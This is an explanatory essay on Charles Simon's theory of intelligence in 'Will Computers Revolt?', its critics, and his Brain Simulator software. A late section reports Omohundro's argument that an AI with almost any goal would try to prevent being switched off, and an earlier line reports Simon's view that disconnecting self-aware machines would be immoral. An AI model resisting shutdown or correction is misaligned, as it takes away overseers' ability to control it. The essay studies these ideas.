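# Charles Simon's account of what intelligence requires in "Will Computers Revolt?"

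## The book and the capabilities it says intelligence needs

Charles J. Simon, an engineer and software developer, published *Will Computers Revolt? Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in 2018. Writing for general readers, he asks whether machines will come to think and how people might live with them if they do. The middle of the book sets out his theory that intelligence is a set of capabilities that work together, and he argues that engineers can build each one. A machine that had them all would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI). Simon contrasts this with narrow AI, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, which can surpass human performance but only within a limited range of tasks.

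Simon has degrees in electrical engineering and computer science. In a May 2020 interview with AI Time Journal, *Interview with Charles Simon, CEO and Founder, FutureAI*, he said his conclusions about AI came from several AI projects and from his work on one of the first digital EEG systems, which record brainwaves. He also wrote Brain Simulator, a neural-network program, in the 1980s and first wrote the book as its companion, according to Content Engine's 2021 press release, *New Book by AI Expert Focuses on Computers Exceeding Human Intelligence*.

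*Will Computers Revolt?* then took decades to finish. According to Foreword Reviews, Simon updated the manuscript in the early 2000s but again left it incomplete. The first edition came out in autumn 2018 with 18 chapters in three sections, which Schweitzer Online lists. In Section I, Simon argues that super-intelligent machines are possible and inevitable. Section II, "What is Intelligence?", covers topics from the evolution of brains to free will, including pattern recognition, knowledge and imagination. Section III is about the future and includes chapters on genius, Asimov's laws of robotics and the Turing test.

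Simon (2020) announced a revised edition in *Rave Reviews! for Will Computers Revolt?* in January 2020, and Foreword Reviews (2021) lists a second edition under the date 29 May 2021. The June 2021 press release describes four sections, including a new one about Simon's software. The US Review of Books refers to the "first twenty-six chapters" and to video links at the end of each chapter. The video links are a feature of the second edition, so Simon probably divided the book differently when he revised it.

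### What Simon means by intelligence

Chapter 2 is titled "What do I Mean by 'Intelligence'?", but reviewers report Simon's answer only loosely. Foreword Reviews' notice of the second edition paraphrases general intelligence as an ability to respond to one's environment, and to learn and grow. By that definition a dog is intelligent and an insect perhaps slightly so, which fits a book with a chapter on "Protozoans, Insects, and Computers". The definition sets no required level of ability, but Simon uses humans as the standard of comparison, according to one reader in NetGalley's *Member Reviews*. The same reader reports that the book treats intelligence as much more than an IQ score.

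Simon defines AGI more exactly in his articles. *Will computers revolt?*, a 2019 journal article that he adapted from a chapter of the book, describes AGI as systems that can "emulate the majority of human thinking tasks" at least as well as an average human. *Development Philosophy Behind AGI*, from 2021, has a stricter definition, which requires the ability to learn and understand any intellectual task that a human can. A program that outperforms the average person at most mental work but cannot learn an unfamiliar card game would meet the 2019 definition but not the 2021 one. The 2019 definition is closer to the book, so "AGI" has that meaning from here on.

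Both definitions concern what a system can do. On Booktopia's page for *Will Computers Revolt?*, the publisher likewise describes intelligence as a number of "specific behaviors" and promises that computers with these abilities "will appear to be intelligent entities". Yet Simon's main complaint about existing AI is about what it lacks internally. He told AI Time Journal that it lacks a basic understanding found in any three-year-old. The two positions fit together only if a machine without understanding must sooner or later behave in ways that reveal the lack. This is an empirical claim, and it implies that a system missing any capability on Simon's list will fail at something ordinary people can do.

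### The eight capabilities

Two reviewers of *Will Computers Revolt?* count eight capabilities, but neither names them. According to Kirkus Reviews, a machine would have to demonstrate all eight before anyone could properly call it thinking, which makes them necessary. The US Review of Books adds that, for Simon, any organism or machine that meets the criteria is intelligent, which makes them sufficient as well. Simon (2020) is more careful in *Introducing Brain Simulator II*, where he claims only that his model includes necessary components of general intelligence and allows that the model may fall short.

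The seven components below are therefore a reconstruction from the chapter titles, the publisher's description, and Simon's articles and interviews. They do not correspond one to one with his eight. In *Development Philosophy Behind AGI*, Simon says his prototype software has eight modules, for vision, hearing, robotic control, learning, modeling, planning, imagining and forethought. The matching number is weak evidence that this is the same list as the book's, since it describes parts of a program and leaves out knowledge, which has a whole chapter in the book.

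Every other capability in this reconstruction depends on sensing and acting. Simon told AI Time Journal that to build an AGI "you must start with a robotic system", because no system can understand that objects exist unless it has several senses and can handle things. A camera alone provides a changing pattern of colour, but a system that can also touch and push things can learn that the shape it sees and the shape it feels belong to one object, which moves when pushed. It can also learn the order of events, because the push comes before the movement. Simon says a system can never learn about cause and effect or the passage of time without a physical environment. He accepts a simulated environment as well as a real one, so embodiment in his sense does not require a physical body.

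Chapter 9 is about recognizing meaning from partial input, since the senses rarely capture the whole of anything. Its title is "Th ablty to rcgnz mening frm prtl inpt", which most readers can decipher despite the missing letters. They do this by finding the known words that best fit the fragments, so recognition depends on what a system already knows. It also depends on accepting inexact matches, since a program that required exact ones would reject every word in that title except "to".

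Chapter 10 covers knowledge. In Simon's account, a mind knows a thing through its links to other things, an idea he later built into software as the Universal Knowledge Store. The entry for a block would link to how it looks and feels, to the word "block", and to what happened the last time somebody dropped one. Simon told AI Time Journal that someone who recalls the words of a poem also recalls their nuances and the images they evoke, and he called this context "one of the bases of true understanding". Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, because a thing can have many links or few. A system that has only processed the word "block" has some of the links but lacks those that come from seeing and handling one.

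Knowledge of this kind accumulates over a lifetime, whereas the internal mental model represents a system's current surroundings, including the parts it cannot sense. The model combines information from the senses into one picture and updates it as the system moves. Simon points out that people know the direction and distance of objects behind them, and that their brains keep track of these as they turn. He notes that a computer can do the same with a few lines of trigonometry. Suppose a robot faces a cup two metres away, makes a quarter-turn to the left and rolls forward one metre. The cup is now two metres to its right and one metre behind it, outside the camera's view, but the model still has the correct position. Small errors in measuring each movement would add up over a long journey, so the model needs fresh input from the senses to correct them.

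Chapter 11 connects modelling to simulation and imagination. Simon uses "imagination" to mean running a possible action through the internal mental model to predict its result before acting: "If I do this, that will happen." Planning repeats this step, using each predicted state as the starting point for the next action. A plan can therefore be no better than the model behind it. Long plans also require a lot of computation. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are nearly ten million sequences to consider, so a practical planner has to discard most of them early.

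To choose an action, a system needs both predictions and goals, the standards by which it rates outcomes. Simon argues in the journal article that programmers cannot write explicit rules for every situation, so they write programs that learn, and these programs need a way to tell which answers are right. In reinforcement learning, a program with a goal repeats behaviours that bring the goal closer and becomes less likely to repeat those that do not. Simon says the resulting behaviour is "entirely the consequence of the goals", which is too strong even by his own account. In the same article, he expects computers with identical hardware to develop radically different ideas because their training differs. Two machines with the same goal but different experience will predict different results, and so may act differently.

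Simon wants an AGI to have goals about being pleasant, useful and safe rather than human goals, which evolved to keep people alive and, in his view, make them territorial and angry. The blogger Nathan Albright objects, in Edge Induced Cohesion's *Book Review* (2019), that Simon looks for computer counterparts to the brain stem, cerebellum and prefrontal cortex but never discusses the limbic system, which Albright connects with love and attachment. Albright is concerned about safety, since a machine with some affection for people would have a reason not to turn on them. The objection is weaker as a criticism of Simon's theory of intelligence, because the theory already uses goals to rate outcomes. It would be stronger if human emotions turned out to do more than that, for instance by directing attention or affecting what people remember.

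The last component is learning from results. In AI Time Journal's *Charles Simon on Brain Simulator II, GPT-3 and AGI* (2020), Simon describes an experience as a triple: a situation, the action taken in it, and the outcome. In a new situation, the system searches for similar stored ones and picks the action with the best outcome. Simon thinks a system could use such triples to learn language, basic physics, and even rudimentary chess. He sees the search as the difficult part because the system has to notice that the present situation resembles an earlier one, which again requires recognition from partial input. Triples also suggest only actions that the system has already tried in a similar situation, whereas imagination, with a good internal model, can predict the result of an action that nobody has yet taken.

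These dependencies make it hard to see how anyone would build the parts one at a time, as Simon expects. In the publisher's description on Booktopia, he predicts that each component "will be developed on its own" because it improves products already in use, as language processing improves internet search. This fits poorly with his view of understanding, because a speech recogniser from one firm and a vision system from another share no links, and with his insistence on starting from a robot. By August 2020 he was treating the matter as open. He told AI Time Journal that the question was whether shortcuts like the hand-written modules in his own software would "merge together into something like general intelligence".

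### A three-year-old with blocks

Simon's *Development Philosophy Behind AGI* uses the example of a small child playing with blocks to show how the parts combine. By seeing and handling the blocks, the child learns that a block is more than its appearance or its name. She finds out that solid blocks do not fall through each other, and that round ones roll while square ones do not. She fits each discovery into what she already knows. When a block goes out of sight, she knows that it still exists because her mental model still includes it. She also realises that a stack must be built before it can fall, which for Simon amounts to understanding the passage of time.

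The article adds, without elaborating, that the child can use her model to imagine and plan. A longer version of the game shows what that would involve. Suppose her goal is to build a tower of five blocks. She can see three, and she recognises a fourth from the corner showing under a blanket. The fifth rolled out of sight behind the sofa a minute ago, but it is still in her model, so she plans to fetch it first. Before stacking anything, she imagines the largest block balanced on the smallest, predicts that the stack will fall, and rates that result as bad. She then imagines the largest block at the bottom, predicts that the tower will stand, and builds it that way. When she puts the round block on the fourth level, the block above it slides off. She stores the situation, her action and the disappointing outcome, and next time she puts the round block on top.

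The example of a child playing with blocks cannot show that each component is necessary, because the child has all of them. Showing that would require a system that lacks one component and fails at a task for that reason. The example also doesn't establish that skill with blocks grows into general intelligence. Simon acknowledged this to AI Time Journal, calling it a huge unknown whether a system that can play with blocks would learn to reason and plan as a child might, and whether its abilities would transfer to AGI. He founded his company, FutureAI, partly to find out.

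### Free will and consciousness

Chapter 12, "Free Will and Consciousness", follows the chapter about modelling and imagination. According to Kirkus Reviews, a machine with the eight capabilities would ultimately be capable of both free will and consciousness. On that view, engineers would not have to find and add either one separately. The reviews do not explain how Simon reaches this conclusion, but the capabilities suggest a possible argument.

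A system that imagines several actions, rates the predicted results against its goals and carries out the best one has made a choice for its own reasons. The child chose the large block for the base in this way. The system can make such a choice while following its program at every step, so this kind of free will satisfies philosophers who think freedom and determinism can coexist, but not anyone who thinks a free agent must have been able to do otherwise in exactly the same circumstances.

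Self-awareness would come from the internal mental model. To predict what will happen "if I do this", a system has to represent itself among the objects around it, including its own position and reach. A fuller model would add its memories, abilities and plans. This reading fits Simon's statement in the journal article that self-awareness is not "an all-or-nothing effect", since a self-model can be more or less complete. He expects self-awareness to emerge gradually, giving the machine and the people around it time to adapt, and he uses this to argue against the science-fiction plot in which a computer suddenly wakes up and attacks its makers.

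A detailed self-model is still not obviously the same as conscious experience. A warehouse robot that tracks the position of its own arm has a simple self-model, but few people would conclude that it feels anything. Edge Induced Cohesion raises a related objection, that Simon lacks a firm understanding of how brain and mind relate and overlooks the possibility that something non-physical contributes to consciousness. The book's opening thought experiment partly answers this. Simon asks readers to imagine replacing a brain's biological neurons with artificial ones, and argues that a neuron is an electrochemical device whose function other materials could reproduce. If he is right, an exact artificial copy of a conscious brain might well be conscious too. But Simon proposes to build a machine that produces the same capabilities by quite different means, and his argument does not establish that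 such a machine would be conscious.

According to Foreword Reviews, Simon believes that if people want to coexist with thinking, self-aware machines and keep enjoying what they can do, disconnecting such a machine would be immoral and the machines should have basic rights.

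## Arguments from brains and children, and the case against 2010s AI

Simon's evidence for these capabilities comes mostly from the human brain and from what small children learn through play. He starts with the brain because it is the only working model of general intelligence. He uses the brain and the example of a three-year-old playing with blocks to argue that a machine must sense the world and act in it to understand it, and that the software for general intelligence must be fairly simple.

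### Why a machine would need a body

Simon spreads his argument for embodiment over several articles and interviews. As premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. A system understands a thing through the links between that thing and everything else the system has sensed, done and learned.
2. General intelligence requires an understanding of certain basic facts, such as that objects persist when nobody can see them, that causes have effects and that time passes.
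3. A system can form the links behind this understanding only by combining several senses and observing the results of its own actions.
4. A system can sense and act only in an environment, real or simulated.
5. Therefore a general intelligence needs several senses, the ability to act, and an environment.

Premise 1 is close to a definition, and few people would dispute premises 2 and 4. The argument depends on premise 3, and especially on the word "only". The child with her blocks shows that handling things is one way to learn about them, but not that it is the only way.

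Simon's concessions weaken premise 3 further. He allows a system fewer senses than a person has. He also plans to start his prototype in a two-dimensional simulation and then move it to a three-dimensional one, where it can learn the simple physics of gravity before it deals with real objects. In a simulation, "touch" is a number that one part of a program passes to another when two outlines meet. If that counts as a sense, many other kinds of input should too.

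The computer scientist Oren Etzioni defended this position against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted AI research to start from mobile robots. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He proposes "softbots", programs that work inside real software such as operating systems and databases. They are cheaper to build and experiment with than robots, and they let researchers avoid many difficulties of perception and movement that Etzioni considers peripheral.

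A program can learn from an operating system much of what Simon wants a child to learn from blocks. A file still exists when the program is looking at another folder. If the program issues a command to delete the file, the file then disappears. A program that does not know what a folder contains has to look before it can complete its plan, and Etzioni reports that a softbot for the UNIX operating system led his group to study this kind of planning with incomplete information. A program can't learn from folders that round things roll, but Simon most stresses persistence, cause and the order of events, which a system could learn without a body in the ordinary sense.

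### Watson, AlphaGo Zero and the missing cases

Simon's best-known example of a system without this experience is Watson, the IBM program that beat two *Jeopardy!* champions. In *Computers will soon outsmart us. Does that make an A.I. rebellion inevitable?*, a Digital Trends article adapted from the book, Simon writes that people understand coffee because they have seen it, poured it, spilled it and scalded themselves with it, while Watson has only "read" about it. He concludes that Watson could not understand coffee, or anything else, as people do because it has not had equivalent experience.

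The word "equivalent" makes this conclusion easy to accept but not very useful. Someone who has never scalded herself lacks part of what Simon knows about coffee, but she can still run a café. Since Simon defines AGI by performance, he needs to show that Watson's lack of experience would make it fail at tasks an average person can do. The coffee example shows what such a failure might involve, but Simon does not report a question about coffee that Watson got wrong.

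AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a more revealing case. It learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and could do nothing except play Go. Cocking, who reviewed the book for Irish Tech News, makes the same point about chess programs, which can beat a person but can't make a cup of tea or open a door. However, he considers AlphaGo Zero "a very different proposition", with implications that need careful thought. Within Go, it had several of the components that Simon asks for. It had a model of the board and a goal, looked ahead to predict the results of moves, and learned from wins and losses.

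Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, explained in December 2018 why success at board games does not carry over easily to the real world. The step from one state to the next is well specified and easy to learn in a board game, he told VentureBeat in remarks that appear in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, but the real world is much harder to work out. The rules of Go determine exactly which position follows each move, so DeepMind could give AlphaGo Zero a perfect model of its world, but nobody can write such a model for a kitchen. AlphaGo Zero therefore supports Simon's view that a general system has to build its own model of its surroundings. It is weaker evidence that such a system needs a body, since a Go board is a simulated environment in which the program observes and acts.

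Simon also doubts that more training would solve the problem. In 2020, he compared backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks by correcting their errors, with the expert systems of earlier decades, which applied rules that programmers had written. He argued that nobody can program enough cases for intelligent decisions across a broad range of situations, and that no system can learn enough of them either. This is true if a system can handle only the cases it has met. But a child also meets a finite number of cases, and because she generalises, she can still build a tower she has never seen. Simon's argument therefore also depends on the claims that the networks of the 2010s generalised too little and that senses and actions would help them generalise better.

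Despite these criticisms, Simon thought AGI was near. In the Digital Trends article he names two obstacles, computing power and knowing what software to write, and he thinks computers may already be powerful enough. He considers brains inefficient. A search of a well-indexed database can be a million or a billion times faster than checking every entry. Boston Dynamics' robots move fluidly with a few processors, whereas people use the 56 billion neurons that Simon attributes to the cerebellum. He says AI already has most of the necessary software, including pattern recognition, knowledge representation and goal-oriented learning, but the pieces do not yet work together very well. He expects common sense to emerge, perhaps in as little as ten years, when Watson's abilities are combined with a robot's senses and movements.

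That forecast assumes that joining the pieces is the easier part of the work. Simon gives no example of common sense emerging from such a combination, and by 2020 he was saying that AGI would also require new algorithms. The Boston Dynamics example raises another difficulty, because he attributes the robots' efficiency to their designers' knowledge of physics, forces and feedback. The robots therefore got some of their knowledge of the physical world from engineers rather than from their own falls. If engineers can supply that much, Simon needs to explain why they could not supply the rest in order to defend premise 3.

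### Can symbols have meaning without senses?

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) offers a better reason why reading about coffee might not be enough. He asks readers to imagine learning Chinese, as a first language, from nothing but a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains one unfamiliar string of characters with other unfamiliar strings, so the learner never discovers what any of them refers to. Codebreakers sometimes decipher unknown languages, but they already know another language and a good deal about the world. Harnad says the learner's task would be just as impossible with the whole of Chinese literature.

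Harnad's solution is to connect some symbols to the senses. A system would keep copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina, and use them to judge how alike two inputs are. It would also learn which features reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and everything else, and Harnad suggests a neural network for this. Once the system has connected "horse" and "stripes" to the world, it can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and could recognise a zebra the first time it sees one.

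Simon's theory of knowledge needs something like this link to the senses. If a mind knows each thing only through its links to other things, its knowledge has the same structure as Harnad's dictionary, which defines words only by other words. Harnad also connects the lack of senses to the cases that programs fail to handle. He describes a program that answers questions about a scene well but turns out to lack the fact that a telephone still exists after somebody hangs up and leaves the room. Programmers can correct that mistake, but he expects others, because each correction only adds more symbols.

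Still, Harnad requires much less than Simon does, claiming only that some symbols need a direct connection to the senses. His zebra example shows how the others can do without one. By the same reasoning, someone who knows what "hot", "liquid" and "bitter" mean could learn about coffee from a description. Harnad also leaves motor skills aside, assuming that his account of the senses will extend to them, so he gives no separate argument that a system must act. And he regards symbol grounding as a problem for models of the human mind, not for AI in general. If a system of pure symbols could produce all the intelligent performance that AI researchers want, he sees no reason to insist that its symbols mean anything to it. He does think grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision, and this part of his argument matters most for AGI in Simon's sense.

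The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects even the claim that thinking requires some senses. He imagines an AI system that has never had any senses or mental images, but judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Nothing about this seems contradictory, so Chalmers concludes that such a "pure thinker" is possible unless somebody can show that thought has a hidden dependence on the senses. He examines several theories that might show this and finds each plausible only in a weak form. For example, sensory experience may be part of the concept *red*, but is much less likely to be part of the concept *two*. Some thoughts may also depend on the body or on movement, but that does not mean that all thoughts do.

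Simon could accept all this and still say that a pure thinker would know little about everyday things such as coffee, because coffee, like red, is harder to understand without senses than the number two is. Chalmers accepts significant limits on what a being without senses could think about. He also considers it very likely that a human born without any working senses, including the internal senses of the body, would never develop the ability to think, although he knows of no such person. His argument is about what is possible in principle, and in practice senses and actions may still be by far the quickest way to teach a machine about the physical world. That would make embodiment very helpful, but neither the example of the child nor Harnad's dictionary argument establishes that it is required, as Premise 3 states.

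### Brooks and the internal mental model

Simon cites Brooks in support of the need for a body, but Brooks's *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) argues against the kind of design Simon proposes. In many earlier robots, one part of the program built a model of the room from the camera image, another used the model to make a plan, and a third carried out the plan. Brooks divided his robots into separate activities that run in parallel, each with its own connection to the sensors and motors. One activity might steer the robot away from obstacles while another makes it wander. No central planner receives a description of the room. Brooks reports that a series of mobile robots built this way operated unsupervised in ordinary offices.

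In the earlier example, Simon's robot rolls past a cup and calculates that the cup is now behind it and to the right. A robot like Brooks's would turn round and look. Looking is often better, since somebody may have moved the cup. It is less useful when the robot has to choose between actions before trying any of them. For example, a robot carrying a full tray down a staircase should be able to tell whether it will fall before it takes a step.

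Planning of this sort gives Simon a good reason to want an internal mental model, but he cannot get that reason from Brooks. If anything, Brooks's robots are evidence against the idea that embodiment leads naturally to a model, because they had bodies and coped with real offices without one. Simon's software modules also exchange information through shared representations, a way of dividing up an intelligent system that Brooks rejected. Simon can consistently agree with Brooks about where to start and disagree about what to build, but Brooks's success then supports only the first half of Simon's theory.

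### What DNA leaves for learning to add

Simon uses DNA to argue that the software for AGI cannot be very complicated. In *Development Philosophy Behind AGI*, he says that thinking takes place in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and that only a small amount of DNA specifies how it forms. This limits how complex the design can be. He therefore expects general intelligence to come from millions of copies of a few fairly simple circuits and rules for connecting them.

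Rough arithmetic partly supports him. The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the genome holds about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. An adult brain has about a hundred trillion connections between neurons, more than 15,000 for every bit. The genome therefore cannot specify each connection and must contain rules that produce similar circuits repeatedly.

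But 750 megabytes can hold a great many rules, and the article gives no estimate of how much of the genome shapes the neocortex. A short program may also be hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at this one.

The limit also applies only to what a child inherits. No gene contains the word "block", the layout of the child's home or her grandmother's face. Harnad similarly argues that a few categories may be innate, but people must learn most of them from experience because evolution could hardly have supplied all the ones they would need. Simon accepts this too, since he expects training to make identical computers think differently. The genome therefore limits the size of the learning system, but the knowledge an adult acquires can be far larger. A developer who found Simon's few simple circuits would still have to give them years of experience, or some substitute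 for it.

This makes the DNA argument less helpful to Simon than it first appears. The neural networks he considers inadequate can also be fairly described as a small number of simple rules, copied many times and shaped by a great deal of training. The size of the genome does not show whether those networks had the wrong rules or had the right sort of rules and too little experience.

The argument also considers only the neocortex, which fits the complaint in Edge Induced Cohesion that the book omits the limbic system. Anatomists usually count the hippocampus as part of that system, and people who lose the hippocampus on both sides of the brain can no longer form lasting memories of events. Simon's account of learning from stored experiences depends on such memories, so it includes this function of the limbic system even if it leaves out the anatomy.

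Simon leaves out emotion because he thinks feelings and instincts would be a poor basis for an AGI, whose main purpose is to be intelligent. That is a reasonable case for leaving out jealousy, but it doesn't explain what would replace the feelings that help a child learn. A child keeps stacking blocks because she enjoys it, and when the stack collapses unexpectedly, she wants to try again. A machine would need a goal with the same effect, such as a preference for situations it can't yet predict. Simon's theory has room for such a goal, so the objection is a reason to add to the theory rather than reject it.

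### Chosen goals and self-preservation

Simon's account of goals leads him to worry more about the people who control an AGI than about the machine itself. In his journal article, he argues that developers will choose its goals, and that it would have an urge to preserve itself only if somebody explicitly programmed one. With backups, he says, an AGI has no need to protect its hardware, and one that resisted replacement would be at a disadvantage against newer designs. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that a planner with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It should try to prevent people from turning it off, because it could then play no chess. Simon's own design would allow a machine to reach this conclusion, since it could imagine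 being switched off, predict the result and rate it against its goal. A backup would make a difference only if the machine expected to be restored with the same goal. Omohundro does not consider the behaviour unavoidable. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post on his website, describes such drives as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Developers would therefore have to train an AGI to accept being switched off, and the training would have to hold in situations they had not foreseen. Jack Lindsey (2026), who studies the inner workings of AI models at the company Anthropic, gives a reason to doubt that it would. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is supposed to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape the character of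 Anthropic's model Claude have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

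## What Simon's own software was built to show, and what it showed

Simon tried to build his components because neither the example of the child with her blocks nor the size of the genome can settle whether they would add up to general intelligence. He says in *AGI Neuron Simulators and More with Charles Simon*, an episode of the podcast Adventures in Machine Learning, that he started writing Brain Simulator II in 2017. He released it as free software in 2020. The 1988 original could simulate 1,200 neurons, while the new program could simulate millions on a desktop computer and let programmers attach ordinary code to any group of them.

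### Neurons and modules

The simulated neurons follow the "integrate and fire" model. Each neuron accumulates charge from spikes, or brief pulses, from other neurons. Each connection, or synapse, has a weight, which is the amount of charge that one spike adds, or removes if the weight is negative. When the charge reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and its charge resets to zero. With a threshold of 1 and a weight of 0.25, it fires on every fourth incoming spike.

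Because charge builds up over time, the order of the spikes matters. In *Machine Learning Is Not Like Your Brain Part Two* (KDnuggets, 2022), Simon describes a neuron with one input weighted 0.5 and another weighted −0.5. If the inputs alternate, the neuron never fires, because each negative spike cancels the positive one before it, but it does fire if two positive spikes arrive first. A perceptron, the simpler unit in most neural networks, multiplies each input's average rate by its weight and adds the results, which gives zero in both cases.

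Simon uses such differences to argue that machine learning works nothing like a brain. Backpropagation has to set particular synapses to particular weights, and he writes in KDnuggets' *The Inescapable Conclusion* (2022) that no known mechanism in the brain could do this. He may be right about brains, but it does not follow that a machine trained by backpropagation can't be intelligent. On the podcast he accepts that either kind of unit could in theory make up any digital circuit. He objects that biological neurons are too slow to run machine learning algorithms, but computers do not have that problem.

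Simon does not require his own design to match biology either. Brain Simulator II uses trigonometry to work out depth from two simulated eyes because nobody knows how neurons do it, he explains in AI Time Journal's *Interview with Charles Simon of FutureAI, Brain Simulator II* (2021). Code that does this kind of work is called a module. Simon sees modules as necessary shortcuts, since nobody wants to wait three years for a program to develop the abilities of a three-year-old. The software had more than 20 types of module at its launch, according to AIwire (2020). Some act as senses, others produce speech or movement, and others simulate an environment. One contains the internal mental model and another the Universal Knowledge Store.

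### Links for a red ball

The Universal Knowledge Store is a graph, a network of nodes, which Simon calls Things, connected by links. According to Future AI Society's *BrainSim3*, which describes a later version of the software, each link has a source, a type and a target, and the type is itself a Thing.

The Thing for a particular red ball would have an "is-a" link to the Thing for balls in general and a "has-colour" link to red. Red has an "is-a" link to colour, and the general ball has links to a round shape, the sounds of the word "ball" and the action of rolling. None of these Things contains any data. Labels such as "red" are for the programmers' convenience, and the program would behave the same with random numbers in their place. Red differs from blue only in its links, some of which lead back to the senses.

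The program can answer whether the red ball rolls even though nobody has stored that fact about this ball. It follows the "is-a" link to balls in general and finds the link to rolling there. This is called inheritance, and it saves a great deal of storage. It also allows exceptions, as in Simon's example of a dog called Tripper, whose link to three legs overrides the four that Tripper would inherit from dogs in general. Another kind of link connects whole statements, so the store can record that the ball rolls *if* the floor is hard.

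Simon thinks human memory must have a similar structure. He says on the podcast that if you tell someone once that "foo" is a colour, she can immediately include it when you ask her to name some colours. He argues that learning by many small adjustments would be too slow for this, and that only a graph with two-way links explains it. The example is good evidence that people can store a fact after hearing it once and recall it starting from either "foo" or "colour". It is weaker evidence for a graph, because a system could also keep recent sentences in a temporary memory and search them. Simon himself also points out that most people cannot say their phone number backwards, so some memories work in only one direction.

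A graph also needs a way to form general rules. *Knowledge Graphs For Understanding* (2025), an unsigned blog post apparently by Simon, describes a small program that looks for shared attributes. If Fido, Rover and Spot all have tails, the program records that dogs in general have tails, and a new dog called Rex inherits one. But if all three dogs wore red collars, the same rule would give Rex a red collar. An adult avoids this mistake by knowing that owners choose collars, and the graph would need many facts like this before its generalisations were reliable.

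### What Sallie learned

Simon's demonstrations use a simulated agent called Sallie. In the first, Sallie finds its way through mazes. At each landmark it stores the situation, the turn it took and the goal or next landmark it reached, so it can later return to any goal it has found. When Sallie recognises a landmark, it also corrects its position in its mental model. It can learn names for places and then go to a place on command.

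Programmers built in much of this, including code to store an experience, code to recognise a landmark from any angle, and a maze module of a few hundred lines. Sallie learned which turn led where. Simon reports no success rate, number of trials or comparison with another program. A simple program that recorded every junction and turn could probably do as well in a fixed maze.

The reuse of the code is more interesting than the maze itself. By August 2020, Sallie was using the same kind of stored experience to learn to push objects. A push at the centre of an object moves it, while a push to one side also turns it. Sallie used what it had learned from experimenting to move an object to a chosen place, which Simon told AI Time Journal was a first step toward understanding cause and effect. The maze module also shares a lot of code with one that connects words to behaviour. This gives some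 support to his view that a few basic functions, applied in different ways, underlie many abilities. However, the programmers found what the tasks had in common, whereas a general intelligence would have to notice such similarities itself. In an earlier interview with AI Time Journal, Simon said that his team discovered common solutions only after solving many problems separately, and then rewrote the code to combine them.

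In the second main demonstration, which concerns language, Sallie hears a stream of syllables with no gaps between words and produces semi-random syllables, much as a baby babbles. Over time it learns which sequences of syllables form words and which sequences of words form phrases. When it receives "mɑmiændædi", it recognises a stored phrase linked to three words it has already learned, "mommy", "and" and "daddy". The knowledge store started with no information about language, so Sallie did learn these words from the input.

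Sallie did not have to learn to hear speech sounds, because its input arrives as a string of distinct ones, whereas a child has to pick them out of noise and cope with speakers who pronounce them differently. Simon again gives no figures for how many words Sallie learned or how often it divided the string correctly. He says the two demonstrations can be combined, so that Sallie relates words to things it sees and touches and answers some questions about them.

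Simon was open about the system's small scale. It worked with "a small number of objects and words", according to PRWeb (2021), a press release for version 1.0. The same release claims abilities that would cover any intellectual task a human can perform, which is very hard to reconcile with that admission. In September 2021, Simon wrote that the prototype operated in a two-dimensional simulated world, could not handle several activities at once and could not respond effectively to a complex series of inputs. A three-year-old who talks while stacking blocks acts in three dimensions, does two things at once and copes with a stream of sights and sounds, none of which Sallie could do.

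### From a robot back to a graph

In March 2022, FutureAI (2022) announced that Sallie could comprehend three-dimensional objects and was now moving to a real robot, with "mobile sensory pods" as its senses. That July, Future AI said that Sallie could learn about an unfamiliar object from a single example, and invited companies to sign up for tests later in the year. The company had raised $2 million. In December it opened an office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and reported a grant to NARS, a Temple University reasoning system whose features it planned to merge into its own system.

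These announcements are press releases, and none includes a score on any task. Neither the company nor any outside group appears to have published benchmark results for Sallie or an account of how the planned tests went.

By April 2024, Simon had founded the non-profit Future AI Society (2024), with Brain Simulator III as its leading project. In *BrainSim3*, an early description of the software, Simon called it "pre-alpha", a stage before even rough test versions, and said that Sallie had not yet been moved from the earlier commercial project. The new program is built around the Universal Knowledge Store instead of simulated neurons. Users can type a statement such as "Fido is a dog" and watch the graph change.

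Two later lines of work don't fit Simon's theory well. According to *Knowledge Graphs For Understanding*, the developers want language models to translate English into links and to supply hundreds of facts about a concept at a time. A language model's facts about coffee would come only from text, and Simon had criticized Watson for the same limitation. The project's vision work in 2025 used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which neural networks had passed 99 percent accuracy in the 1990s. The goal is to turn a photograph of a cat on a chair into links that the store can reason about. The author writes that the wider project is "not there yet."

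The newest version is Future AI Society's *Brain Simulator Thought*, in which links are also nodes and can have their own attributes. In March 2026 its developers were still uploading it, and their list of open items included testing and documentation. The best test of Simon's case for embodiment would be to compare a system that senses and acts with an otherwise identical one that learns only from text. He has not reported such an experiment in the six years since Brain Simulator II appeared.

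### How much a brain can hold

Simon also used his neurons to estimate how much a person knows. Synapses carry signals in only one direction, so a node with two-way links needs several neurons, and he built one from eight. He guesses that a real brain uses about 100, because neurons die and evolution doesn't produce tidy designs. Dividing the neocortex's 16 billion neurons by 100 gives him a maximum of 160 million Things. Elsewhere he puts the figure at about a hundred million or at tens of millions, and he suggests that one million might be enough for actual intelligence.

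The number of neurons is fairly secure. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, also gives 16 billion for the cerebral cortex, and the three studies it compares have averages between about 10 and 21 billion. The number of neurons per Thing is much less certain, and it makes far more difference:

| Neurons per Thing | Things in 16 billion neurons |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2 billion |
| 100 | 160 million |
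| 160 | 100 million |
| 1,600 | 10 million |
| 16,000 | 1 million |

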